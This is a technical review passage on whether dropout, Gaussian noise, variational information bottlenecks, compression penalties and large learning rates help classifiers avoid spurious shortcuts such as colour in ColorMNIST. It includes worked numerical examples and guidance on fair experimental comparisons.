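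Bishop considered noise on the inputs, and Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) extended the calculation to noise on the activations of every layer in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*. The main penalty is then a sum over layers of the noise variance times the squared derivatives of the network's output with respect to that layer's activations. They checked the approximation on six-layer networks with noise variances from 0.1 to 4. The penalty was larger than all the higher-order terms combined at every random initialisation they tried, and it stayed larger for the first 100 training steps. Networks trained with the penalty instead of the noise followed almost the same course as those trained with the noise, with similar test loss throughout.

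For classification with cross-entropy, the weight on the squared derivatives depends on the prediction. With two classes, the penalty is ½σ²*q*(1 − *q*)(*f*′)², where *q* is the predicted probability of one class and *f* is now its log-odds. The weight *q*(1 − *q*) is 0.25 for an undecided prediction, 0.19 at 75% confidence and 0.09 at 90%. A classifier can therefore lower the penalty by becoming either more confident or less sensitive. On ColorMNIST, colour justifies 90% confidence and the digit only 75%, so this weighting favours colour, the shortcut.

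Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) proved in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* that the penalty from dropout or additive noise does not depend on the true label in any generalised linear model, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. This result does not hold for deeper networks. Helmbold and Long (2016), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, give a small ReLU network that outputs 0 when the target is 8, for a squared error of 64. Dropping half the units at random sometimes makes the output positive and lowers the average error to 54, so the dropout penalty is negative. A different target would change the penalty.

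### One core feature and a larger shortcut

A linear classifier with two features shows how these penalties treat a shortcut. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1. In training, the core feature *x*₁ equals *y* and the shortcut *x*₂ equals 3*y*, so both predict the label perfectly. The score is *f* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and the loss is (*f* − *y*)². Each feature's *contribution* to the prediction is its weight times its size, so *c*₁ = *w*₁ for the core feature and *c*₂ = 3*w*₂ for the shortcut. Any two contributions that add up to 1 fit the training data exactly, so the training method determines the split between them.

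**Without noise**, gradient descent from zero grows the weights in the ratio 1:3, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the size of its feature. The weights end at 0.1 and 0.3. Their contributions to the score are 0.1 and 0.9, a ratio of 1:9, because a feature's size affects both its weight and the value that the weight multiplies. If the shortcut flips at test time, a positive example scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the classifier gets it wrong.

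**Additive Gaussian noise** on the features adds a ridge penalty (weight decay) of σ²(*w*₁² + *w*₂²) to the loss. This formula is exact because the score is linear, so *f*″ is zero. The optimal weights are 1/(10 + σ²) and 3/(10 + σ²), which are smaller than before but still in the ratio 1:3, so the contributions stay at 1:9 whatever the noise level. This is reasonable because the larger feature is more reliable when both features receive equally strong noise.

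**Dropout** multiplies each contribution by a random factor with variance *p*/(1 − *p*), so it adds

[*p*/(1 − *p*)] (*c*₁² + *c*₂²)

to the loss. This penalty depends on the contributions, not on the weights, and a given total costs least when the features share it equally. At *p* = 0.5 each contributes one third. When the shortcut flips, the two cancel and the score is zero, which is a tie.

| Training | Core contribution | Shortcut contribution | Score for a positive example when the shortcut flips |
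|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.80 |
| Additive Gaussian noise, σ = 1 | 0.09 | 0.82 | −0.73 |
| Dropout, *p* = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

Multiplicative Gaussian noise with the same variance as the dropout factor would give the same result as dropout.

Dropout is insensitive to feature size in nonlinear models as well as linear ones. Helmbold and Long proved that in ReLU networks of any depth trained with squared loss, rescaling the input features doesn't change how well the networks that minimise the dropout objective fit the data, because adjusting the first layer's weights can undo the rescaling without changing that objective. Weight decay lacks this property. In a two-layer network, it can set every weight to zero when the input is small, even if the input predicts the target.

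However, the theorem describes the minimum of the objective, which training may not reach. In the two-feature example, the contributions are in the ratio 1:9 after the first gradient step, even with dropout. They become equal only as training converges, and the core feature adjusts more slowly, so stopping early would preserve much of the shortcut's advantage. In a deep network, gradient starvation may keep the network from learning the core feature at all, as in Pezeshki's toy problem, where dropout did not help.

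### When the features vote

Now suppose there are three shortcuts of size 3 and one core feature of size 1. Without noise, the core feature contributes 1/28 and each shortcut contributes 9/28. Dropout at *p* = 0.5 gives all four a contribution of 0.2. If the shortcuts flip together, the score is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, compared with −0.93 without noise. Dropout reduces the error, but the three shortcuts still outweigh the core feature. A higher dropout rate shrinks all four contributions by the same factor, so the score stays negative.

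Dropout works better when core features outnumber shortcuts. With three core features of size 1 and one shortcut of size 3, training without noise gives the shortcut three quarters of the total score, so flipping the shortcut produces a score of −0.5. With dropout, the score after the flip is 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4, and the answer is right. Noise does force the network to keep several features here, but whether this helps depends on how many of them are core features.

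Dropout acts on individual units, and a hidden layer can encode the same feature in many of them. The dropout penalty on a contribution *c* from one unit is proportional to *c*², and spreading that contribution evenly over *k* units divides the penalty by *k*. A network can therefore make a shortcut robust to dropout by copying it across units, without learning anything about the core feature.

The examples so far assume that every feature predicts the label perfectly. On ColorMNIST neither feature does, and the shortcut, colour, is more accurate than the digit. If colour and digit are each represented by one number, equal to the label 90% and 75% of the time respectively, the least-squares classifier gives colour 3.3 times the weight of the digit. Dropout at *p* = 0.5 lowers this ratio to 2.1, and a rate of 0.9, which some researchers use for fine-tuning, lowers it to 1.7. As the rate approaches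 1, the ratio falls to 1.6, which is the ratio of the two features' correlations with the label. The classifier therefore follows colour whenever the two features disagree, and would score 10% at test at any dropout rate.

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* describes naive Bayes, a classifier that trains each feature separately and multiplies the predictions, as an extreme case of dropout. When features are trained separately, a strong feature can't prevent a weak one from being learned, but a feature that predicts better on its own still gets more weight. Dropout cancels the advantage a feature gets from its size, but its penalty does not distinguish core features from shortcuts.

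In text, dropout may even favour the shortcut. For logistic regression, Wager and colleagues found that the dropout penalty on a feature's weight comes only from examples in which the feature is present, and that it is small if the classifier is confident about them. Dropout therefore allows large weights on rare features that strongly indicate a label. They tested this with 50 informative features, each active in 4% of examples, and 1,000 uninformative ones that were always active. On test examples with some informative feature active, dropout was 73% accurate and ridge regression 66%. Many annotation artefacts in SNLI, such as negation words, are also rare and strongly indicate a label, so dropout on a bag-of-words classifier should penalise them only lightly. The argument doesn't carry over directly to BERT, because BERT spreads each word's influence over a dense vector.

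### Learned noise follows the label loss

A VIB starts from the same calculation but lets σ differ between dimensions. For a linear classifier with squared loss, noise in a dimension with weight *w* adds *w*²σ² to the prediction loss. The KL term, meanwhile, rewards noise. Keeping only the terms that involve σ, the total for this dimension is

*w*²σ² + ½β(σ² − ln σ²),

which is smallest at σ² = β/(β + 2*w*²). The more the classifier relies on a dimension, the less noise it gets. Fixed noise has no such feedback, because its strength stays the same however useful a dimension turns out to be.

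This feedback depends on how relevant a feature is to the training labels, and a shortcut is relevant by that standard. With β = 0.01 and the weights that plain training found in the two-feature example, the shortcut's weight of 0.3 gives σ = 0.23 and the core feature's weight of 0.1 gives σ = 0.58, so the shortcut gets less noise than the core feature. This holds only at this point in training, since in a real VIB the weights and means change along with the noise, and the penalty may eventually remove one of two redundant features.

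Yu and colleagues observed the same sorting of units in practice. Only the units that helped most with the task kept low noise. The rest had high noise and negative means, so many of them never activated after the ReLU and could be pruned. This pruning identifies units that are useless for the training task, so it would miss a unit that detects the shortcut, which is useful for that task.

Noise that varies between examples creates a further risk. One version of the method by Yu and colleagues sets a target for each example's noise, averaged over units. Examples that are hard to classify become noisier and influence training less, which helps if they are mislabelled. But a network that relies on a shortcut can't distinguish mislabelled examples from those that contradict the shortcut. Adding noise to images of waterbirds on land would reduce the influence of some of the few training images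 that show the background is unreliable.

The 2012 dropout paper already reported slightly better results when each unit's dropout rate depended on how much the unit helped on validation data, and it suggested making the rates a learned function of the input. Rates based on validation data could, in principle, favour core features, but only if the shortcut does not hold in those data, and ordinary validation data contain the same shortcut as the training set.

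### The case against relevance-blind noise

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that dropout lowered BERT's scores on three small language tasks, while VIB, which learns its noise, raised them. They conjecture that noise applied regardless of what is relevant to the output makes the relevant information harder to learn from little data. This is plausible because, with few examples, the useful signal is already hard to distinguish from chance patterns. Fixed noise weakens that signal as much as everything else, whereas learned noise can leave it intact.

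Their comparison doesn't isolate this effect. They applied dropout to all of BERT's layers but VIB only to the final sentence representation, so the two methods differed in where the noise was added as well as how it was chosen. VIB also added new layers, and with those layers but no noise (β = 0), the model kept more than half of VIB's gain in accuracy or correlation on each task. In their experiments on subsets of larger datasets, dropout sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, even with 200 examples.

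They support the conjecture by citing *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (Igl, Ciosek and colleagues, 2019), which tested VIB and dropout at the same layer of the same network. Each training example was a list of 100 numbers containing two patterns, each of which indicated the example's class out of five. A long pattern filled the whole list, and a shorter one replaced 20 of the numbers at one of three positions. Only the short patterns also appeared in the test data, so test performance measured how much a network relied on them. All the networks fitted the training data perfectly, but VIB was the only regulariser with which the network learned the short patterns when data were scarce or when the two kinds of pattern were almost equally general.

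This is good evidence that VIB can help, but not that dropout does harm, since dropout performed about as well as the other techniques. The task also favoured compression, because the experimenters gave the misleading pattern more variants per class, which made it less general. In ColorMNIST, by contrast, the colour is simpler than the digit. Igl and colleagues did find that dropout hurt the performance of an agent learning a video game by trial and error. They argue that noise disturbs the agent's actions, and therefore the data it collects, and makes the training updates less stable. Much of that explanation doesn't apply to a classifier trained on a fixed dataset, because the classifier doesn't choose its own data.

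Other results contradict a broad version of the conjecture. Liu and colleagues trained the same small vision transformer on different fractions of ImageNet and found that the best dropout rate was higher when there was less data, and zero when there was enough. In roughly the first 1,000 steps of training, dropout also made the gradient from each small batch agree better with the gradient from the whole dataset. With only 75 training examples, dropout beat ridge regression in the simulation by Wager and colleagues. *R-Drop* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) improved BERT on small tasks by running each example through two random dropout patterns and penalising differences between the predictions. This raised accuracy from 68.2% to 71.1% on RTE, a small inference dataset. Neither the dropout nor the added penalty uses the label, though the gain may come from the penalty alone.

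What survives is a narrower claim, that relevance-blind noise hurts when fine-tuning a pretrained model on very little data. There the useful features already exist, and noise may disrupt them more than it prevents overfitting. A direct test would compare four versions of the same network, with the same added layers and with noise at the same place:

1. no noise;
2. fixed noise, with its strength tuned on validation data;
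3. learned noise, as in VIB;
4. learned noise whose standard deviations are shuffled between dimensions.

The shuffled version has the same total noise as the learned one, but the amount in each dimension no longer depends on that dimension's relevance. The shuffling has to change with every batch, or the network could move its useful features to the quieter dimensions. All versions also need the same limit on the size of the means, because larger means would reduce the effect of the noise. If the conjecture is right, fixed and shuffled noise should both do worse than no noise on small training sets, and the gap should close as the sets grow. Learned noise should not have the same disadvantage. If shuffled noise does as well as learned noise, matching noise to relevance isn't the reason for VIB's advantage.

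Such a test should report accuracy on ordinary and out-of-distribution data separately. Noise that preserves whatever predicts the training labels could make it easier to learn from 200 examples, but it could also preserve a shortcut and so make the classifier rely on it more.

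## When compression removes a shortcut and when it keeps it

Learned noise can preserve a shortcut. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues nevertheless expect a bottleneck to discard shortcuts, because they think a network needs more features to succeed with shortcuts than without them.

### Many superficial cues or a few deep features

They argue that a model can solve natural language inference without annotation artefacts, so the artefacts are redundant once it has the deep semantic features the task requires. Each artefact is only a weak cue, so they hypothesise that a model would need many artefacts to match the accuracy of a few deep features. Because a bottleneck limits information, it should keep the deep features and drop the artefacts.

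More cues do not necessarily mean a higher penalty, because the rate measures only the information in the representation that reaches the classifier, however many cues the encoder used to compute it. Suppose an input contains 101 separate cues, each of which matches a binary label 60% of the time. Passing on all of them would take about 99 bits. But the encoder can pass on only their majority value, which takes 1 bit and matches the label about 98% of the time. A deep feature that determines the label also takes 1 bit, so the penalty is nearly the same for both.

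The encoder in their model could easily combine cues this way, because the bottleneck comes after BERT. With three classes, 1.58 bits are enough to pass on a finished prediction, whatever features it is based on. The number of cues would matter if the noise were applied before the network combined them, for instance to individual words.

The artefacts are also probably not fully redundant. SNLI's crowd workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label, so even where readers could disagree about whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, its wording may reveal which label the worker had in mind. The artefact would then give information about the label beyond what the meaning of the sentences provides.

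Whether compression removes a shortcut therefore depends on how much each feature reveals about the label, alone and in combination. The table shows three cases with two-valued features and equally common labels. Encoding either feature alone takes 1 bit.

| Situation | Label information in core feature | In shortcut | In both together | Bits needed to encode both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature always right, shortcut right 90% of the time | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.47 |
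| Both always right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ColorMNIST: shape right 75% of the time, colour 90% | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 1.88 |

### When the core feature determines the label

If the core feature always predicts the label correctly, adding a weaker shortcut doesn't improve the prediction. Encoding both takes 1.47 bits instead of 1, so any penalty on information favours the core feature alone, and compression should remove the shortcut.

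*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) develops a theory of this situation. They call core features *fully informative* if the rest of the input adds nothing about the label once the core features are known, and *partially informative* otherwise. They argue that core features are fully informative in most datasets labelled by people, because people label a photograph by the animal, not the background. An exception is a photograph so blurred that the labeller has to guess from the background.

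In their simplest example, the label equals a core feature *x*₁, which is 0 or 1, and the shortcut *x*₂ usually has the same value. A linear classifier answers 1 if

*w*₁(*x*₁ − ½) + *w*₂(*x*₂ − ½) ≥ 0.

The classifier makes no training errors as long as *w*₁ is larger than the absolute value of *w*₂, so plain training can leave some weight on the shortcut. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the classifier is right whether *x*₂ is 0 or 1. But if *x*₂ rises to 3 in some new setting, an example with *x*₁ = 0 scores −0.5 + 1.25 = 0.75 and is misclassified. The error-free representation with the lowest entropy contains only *x*₁, so a classifier that uses that representation is unaffected by *x*₂.

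Ahuja and colleagues turn this into two training objectives. *IB-ERM* selects, from all classifiers whose average training loss is below a threshold, the one whose output has the lowest entropy. *IB-IRM* adds the constraint that the final classifier must be optimal in every training *environment* at once. This constraint comes from invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and his co-authors tested on ColorMNIST. IRM requires data from several environments, such as the two ColorMNIST training sets, which differ in how often colour agrees with the label.

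In practice, they minimise a sum over environments *e*:

Σₑ [*R*ₑ + λ‖∇*R*ₑ‖² + γ Var(Φ)].

Here *R*ₑ is the loss in environment *e*. The gradient term measures how far the final classifier is from optimal in that environment. Var(Φ) is the variance of the representation Φ. The variance replaces entropy because it is easier to compute and limits how large the entropy can be. Setting λ to zero gives IB-ERM. The practical method doesn't sample the representation, so experiments with it test compression but not learned noise.

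For linear classification with fully informative core features, Ahuja and colleagues prove that every solution of IB-ERM or IB-IRM is robust to arbitrary changes in the shortcut. Plain training and IRM lack this guarantee. The proof assumes that a gap separates the two classes in the core features and that core features at test time stay within the range seen in training. Without the second assumption, no algorithm can offer a guarantee, because several boundaries fit the training data equally well but classify points outside that range differently.

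The proof also assumes that the shortcut is a linear function of the core features plus noise. Compression is best at removing this kind of shortcut, because a noisy copy of the core features adds entropy but no information about the label.

The penalty can also speed up learning. In the two-feature example, gradient descent eventually makes the shortcut's weight negligible even without a penalty, but slowly. When the shortcut agreed with the core feature 90% of the time, the paper's bounds put the ratio of shortcut weight to core weight at no more than 0.001 with the penalty and at least 0.09 without it at the same point in training.

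The experiments mostly agree with the theory. In a linear version of the cow-versus-camel task, the background signal was 100 times larger than the animal signal. With three training environments, plain training had a test error of 42% and IB-ERM had a test error of 0%. The table gives test accuracy on images. Terra Incognita contains photographs of wild animals from different locations, and COCO contains photographs of everyday objects. Ahuja and colleagues assumed that the core features in both datasets are fully informative, but did not measure this.

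| Dataset | Core features | Plain training | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST variant in which colour adds nothing to shape | Fully informative | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Terra Incognita | Fully informative (assumed) | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO | Fully informative (assumed) | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |
| Original ColorMNIST | Partially informative | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |

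On the first three datasets, compression alone raised accuracy by 7 to 12 percentage points, and adding the invariance constraint did not raise it further.

*Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (Kudo, 2025) reports a similar effect from *label smoothing*, which trains a classifier toward slightly less than full confidence in the correct label. Kudo shows that this acts much like a bottleneck on the classifier's output. In one experiment, each image contained a complete digit and twelve redundant fragments cropped from it. Maps of the image regions that influenced the prediction highlighted the fragments after ordinary training, but only the complete digit after label smoothing. Accuracy was about 98% in both cases. The fragments always came from the correct digit, so the experiment doesn't show whether label smoothing helps when fragments are misleading.

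### When both features are perfect predictors

If the shortcut and the intended feature are both right on every training example, either one supplies all the information about the label and takes 1 bit to encode. The bottleneck objective therefore has the same value whichever feature the model keeps.

Adjusting β doesn't help. When the input determines the label, a representation can consist entirely of information about the label, so each bit of rate adds one bit of predictive information. At every β below 1, the best choice is therefore to keep all the label information, whichever feature it comes from. Kudo points out that randomly replacing the answer with a constant compresses the representation further, but this doesn't affect which feature the answer came from.

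*Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem using the *minimal sufficient statistic*, the smallest summary of the input that retains everything the input reveals about the label. The paper compares the training data with an ideal distribution in which no shortcut predicts the label, and assumes that the two differ only in how often each input occurs. If every possible input occurs in training, the training data and the ideal distribution have the same minimal sufficient statistic, so perfect compression would leave no shortcut. If some inputs, such as cows on sand, never occur in training, the summary may contain the background instead of the animal.

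One example is a small recurrent network that had to compute a digit from several pairs of numbers in a sequence. In one version of the training data, a special string of letters marked a pair that gave the answer by itself. The network scored 100% on sequences with the marker and 10.3% on sequences without it, where guessing would score about 10%.

A second version shows that a network can also miss part of the core rule. Each pair contributed the difference between its numbers if the second was larger, and zero otherwise. In training, the second number of the last pair was always larger, so the network never had to compare the two. It scored 99.9% on similar sequences but 14.7% when the last pair's second number was not larger. Perfect compression could cause the same failure, because the result of a comparison contains no information if it is always the same.

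Neither experiment used a bottleneck. Zhou and colleagues argue that plain training approximates compression, but their argument depends on an assumption about the input distribution and on earlier claims that deep networks compress without an explicit penalty. Their results therefore show that the training data did not determine the right rule, but not how a bottleneck would have affected which rule the network learned.

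Compression can even favour the shortcut when it has lower entropy than the core feature. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) gives an example in which the core feature takes six values from −4 to 4 and its sign determines the label. Within each training environment, the shortcut takes only one positive and one negative value, and its sign also matches the label. IB-ERM and IB-IRM select the shortcut because its entropy is 1 bit, compared with 2.58 bits for the core feature. When the shortcut reverses at test, every prediction is wrong. The invariance constraint doesn't prevent this, because the shortcut is equally reliable in all the training environments.

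Deng and Jia prove that plain training, IRM, IB-ERM and IB-IRM can all fail whenever a linear boundary on the shortcut separates the training classes and the shortcut has lower entropy than the core feature. Their comparison depends on a linear encoder, which must pass on all six values of the core feature. A more flexible encoder could pass on only the core feature's sign, which takes 1 bit, and the two features would again be tied in entropy.

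Compression sometimes made results worse in the paper's experiments. One dataset had a core feature that separated the classes by a much wider margin than the shortcut did, which helps plain training find the core feature. With three training environments, plain training had a test error of 18%, but IB-ERM had 50%. The paper's method changes the features that the bottleneck has extracted, and a person judges whether the label should change too. If not, the method removes those features and trains again. It works because the person's judgments add information about the task that the training data lack.

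### When the shortcut is stronger

On ColorMNIST, the core feature is noisy and the shortcut predicts the label better. A feature that matches an evenly split, two-valued label with probability *p* contains 1 − H(*p*) bits of information about it, where H(*p*) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. This gives

- shape: 1 − H(0.75) = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits;
- colour: 1 − H(0.90) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

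The two features overlap, so their combined information is less than the sum. They indicate the same label on 70% of images, and that label is then correct 96.4% of the time, which leaves 0.22 bits of uncertainty. On the other 30%, colour is right three times in four, which leaves 0.81 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is

0.7 × 0.22 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.40 bits,

so both features together contain 0.60 bits. Shape adds only 0.07 bits to colour, whereas colour adds 0.41 bits to shape.

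The value of a representation is its label information minus β times its rate. For the three simplest encodings this gives:

| Encoding | Label information | Rate | Value at β = 0.01 | Value at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Colour only | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Both | 0.60 | 1.88 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

Encoding both features is best when β is below about 0.08, and encoding colour alone is best above that. Shape alone is never best, because it takes as many bits as colour and is less informative about the label. The same is true if the encoder adds noise to either feature. As β increases, an ideal bottleneck therefore discards shape before colour. Keeping both features doesn't help at test time either, because the best guess still follows colour.

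Ahuja and colleagues report 50.2% accuracy for IB-ERM on the original ColorMNIST, which is surprising because their theory predicts no benefit there. A classifier that always gives the same answer would score about 50%, so the penalty may have removed nearly all the information. Deng and Jia used the same levels of colour agreement and found 9.9% accuracy for both plain training and IB-ERM. These results give little reason to think that compression made the network use shape.

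The shortcut survives because colour depends on the label after the random flips, so it contains information about the flips that shape lacks. Suppose the dataset's builders had instead matched colour to the original digit class 90% of the time and only then flipped a quarter of the labels. Colour would match the final label 70% of the time and contain 0.12 bits of information about it, all of which shape also contains. Compression should then remove colour, even though shape would still predict the final label correctly only 75% of the time. Whether compression removes a shortcut therefore depends on whether the shortcut contains information about the label that the core feature lacks.

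Ahuja and colleagues rely on the invariance constraint to handle partially informative features. Colour is more reliable in one ColorMNIST training set than in the other, so no single classifier based on colour is optimal for both, whereas shape is equally reliable in both. IRM reached 67.0% at test, and adding compression raised this to 67.7%, well within the variation between runs. IRM used information about which environment each image belonged to to rule out colour, and an ordinary VIB doesn't have that information.

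Even training with environments doesn't guarantee success. Deng and Jia measured accuracy of only 20.4% for IRM and 43.8% for IB-IRM on their version of ColorMNIST, and the IB-IRM result varied widely between runs.

### How the amount of data changes the choice

The rate doesn't measure how complicated a feature is to compute. *Description length* does, and it gives a different account of when a network abandons a shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest message from which a receiver who already has the inputs could reconstruct the labels. The message first describes the model and then corrects its errors, so for *N* examples its expected length is

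model cost + *N* × average loss per example.

A simple shortcut adds little to the model's description length but may leave a high loss on every example. A complex core feature adds more, but only once, so enough data can make it worthwhile. Marty and colleagues estimate the added length from how quickly a network learns the feature, summing its excess loss as it learns, so a feature that a network can learn from a few examples adds little.

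An experiment on coloured digits tested this. In one set-up, shape determined the label and colour matched it 75% of the time. A classifier that uses only colour leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about each label. If describing a classifier that uses shape took 1,000 more bits, the shape classifier would give the shorter total message after about 1,230 examples. The networks relied on colour when they had little data and switched to shape when they had more.

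In another set-up, more data made the networks less robust. Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, so shape was right 85% of the time. Colour predicted the final label exactly within each of two equally common environments, but the colours swapped labels between environments, so colour alone was useless. A small watermark identified the environment and therefore which label each colour indicated. To use the watermark, a network had to memorise 50 patterns for each environment. Networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermark once they had enough examples to learn the patterns.

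Across all configurations, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched features correlated at 0.976. This is strong support for the theory, though in a simple setting where the networks had only two hidden layers. The theory also assumes that a model uses one kind of feature at a time, whereas the networks shifted gradually.

More data alone would not make the network abandon colour on ColorMNIST, where colour is both simpler than shape and more predictive. If shape again took 1,000 bits to encode, adding it to colour would save 0.07 bits per example. The total saving would exceed those 1,000 bits after about 14,000 examples, but the network's predictions would still follow colour.

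Unlike the rate, description length gives some support to the argument about many superficial cues, because a rule that combines a hundred arbitrary cues needs a long description. But a single strong shortcut, such as colour, is usually simpler than the core feature. The model's description length per example shrinks as the dataset grows, while the VIB penalty per example stays the same unless someone lowers β. More data can therefore justify a complex core feature under description length without changing what an ideal VIB keeps.

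### Large learning rates

Compressible networks can be robust to spurious correlations without any penalty on information. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, varied the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each weight update. They used a version of ColorMNIST in which shape determines the label and colour contradicts it on 2.5% of training images. As the learning rate of a standard vision network rose from 0.001 to 0.25, accuracy on test images whose colours were unrelated to the label rose from about 68% to 92%. The network also became easier to prune, with a score for how much accuracy it keeps after losing 10% to 90% of its units rising from 0.25 to 0.77.

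Their explanation is that large updates quickly make a network more confident while it still relies on colour, so it becomes confidently wrong about the examples that contradict the shortcut. With two classes and a score of 2 in favour of whichever label the colour indicates, the loss is 2.13 on an example that contradicts colour and 0.13 on one that follows it. The 2.5% of examples that contradict colour then account for 30% of the total loss, and at a score of 8 for more than 99%. These examples therefore come to dominate training, much as if they had been given extra weight. Consistent with this, the networks in which they reached the largest share of the loss also had the highest test accuracy.

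The robustness probably doesn't come from the compression. Some learning rates were large enough to improve accuracy and make the network easier to prune, but not to make its activations sparser, and Barsbey and colleagues conclude that sparsity is a by-product. A network that is easy to prune also doesn't necessarily have a low information rate, since a few active units can still transmit a great deal of information about the input. Like the theorem for IB-ERM, these experiments concern data in which the core feature determines the label, so they don't show whether a large learning rate would help when the shortcut is the better predictor.

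## How to test whether the noise made the difference

A stochastic bottleneck adds noise to a network, but it also adds extra layers, a narrower representation, a penalty in the loss and more settings to tune. Any of these could change the network's accuracy on OOD data. In the language tests by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, more than half of VIB's gain remained without the noise.

### Four versions of one network

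A fair comparison trains four versions on the same data with the same schedule:

1. **No bottleneck.** The classifier receives the encoder's ordinary representation.
2. **Deterministic bottleneck.** The network has the same extra layers and width as VIB, but passes on μ with no noise and no rate penalty.
3. **Fixed noise.** The layer passes on μ + ε, with σ = 1 for every dimension and input. The KL term shrinks to ½μ² per dimension and keeps the means from outgrowing the noise.
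4. **Learned noise.** This is the full VIB.

Comparing no bottleneck with the deterministic bottleneck shows the effect of the width and the added layers. Comparing the deterministic bottleneck with fixed noise shows the combined effect of the randomness and the penalty that makes it effective. Comparing fixed noise with learned noise shows whether it helps for the network to learn where the noise goes.

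In a fair comparison, fixed and learned noise should let through the same amount of information. Matching their KL terms doesn't guarantee this, because a VIB can lower its KL term without losing information by shrinking μ and σ in proportion. This is impossible with σ fixed at 1, so equal KL terms would leave the fixed-noise version with less information. After training, one can estimate the information let through directly by comparing each input's distribution with the mixture over all *N* inputs in a held-out set. This estimate can't exceed ln *N*, or 9.2 nats for 10,000 inputs, so it only works when the true value is well below that.

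In *Navigating Noise*, Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues (2023) compared many kinds of noise and avoided this problem by leaving out learned noise. They tuned the strength of their Gaussian weight noise as a fixed hyperparameter rather than learning it, which would have meant changing the architecture. They also point out that earlier studies of noise lacked thorough tuning and rarely tested under distribution shift.

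All four versions need the same number of tuning trials. If the settings made no difference and scores varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 runs would still beat the best of 5 by 1.4 points on average. VIB can easily end up with more trials than the other versions because it adds a width, a β and a schedule to the search. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) gave every method 20 random settings and repeated the whole study three times, including the search, so that its error bars would reflect luck in the search.

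The test also needs several random seeds. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI with five seeds and tested it on pairs where the two sentences share their words but the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis. Accuracy averaged 38.9%, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points. With that much variation, a ten-point gain from a single run could come from the seed alone.

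It also helps to test the bottleneck on a problem where it should work in theory. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, built a toy problem in which the sign of the core feature always gives the label and the sign of the shortcut gives it 90% of the time. An ideal bottleneck would keep only the core feature. Their VIB also used the shortcut, and shifting the shortcut by 1 was enough to cause errors. They suggest several possible causes, including the approximate objective and the optimiser, but don't settle on one. If an implementation fails on a problem this simple, its failure on photographs is weak evidence against the theory.

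### Choosing the settings

Choosing β requires a validation set, and if that set comes from the training distribution, it contains the shortcut. On ColorMNIST, a network that used only shape would score 75% on such data, while one that still used colour would score 90%, so tuning would reject the β that removed the shortcut. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports this kind of failure, in which checkpoints did well on validation data but poorly at test, and attributes it to the spurious correlation in the validation set.

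Tuning on data from the target distribution avoids the problem but assumes that such data is available. With enough of it, one could simply train on it.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that many papers on OOD methods either used untested selection rules or didn't say how they had chosen their settings. They distinguish three rules:

- **Held-out training data.** This assumes that the test data resemble the training data.
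- **Leave one domain out.** Given several training sets, train on all but one, validate on the one left out, and average over all such splits. This assumes that the test data differ from the training sets much as those differ from one another.
- **Oracle.** Validate on data from the test distribution. To limit the advantage, they allowed each method 20 looks at these data and no early stopping.

The rule can change which method scores best. The table gives their ColorMNIST results. Each score is an average over the colourings, with each one used in turn as the test set, which is why plain training scores well above 10%.

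| Selection rule | Plain training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out training data | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave one domain out | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM has a large advantage only if the experimenter can tune on the test distribution.

None of the eight specialised methods beat plain training by more than one point on average across seven image datasets, under any of the selection rules. Plain training with a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning also matched or beat the best published results on four standard datasets. After this, beating a weak baseline was no longer enough to show progress. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method without a selection rule is incomplete, and that researchers should label oracle results as such.

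Their result is less discouraging for work on shortcuts than it seems, because only one of the seven datasets, ColorMNIST, is built around a reversed shortcut. In the other six, mainly the look of the images changes, for instance from photographs to sketches. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and did find consistent gains in worst-group accuracy where the main problem was a spurious correlation or unequal class sizes. They found little or no gain where some kinds of example were rare or absent from training.

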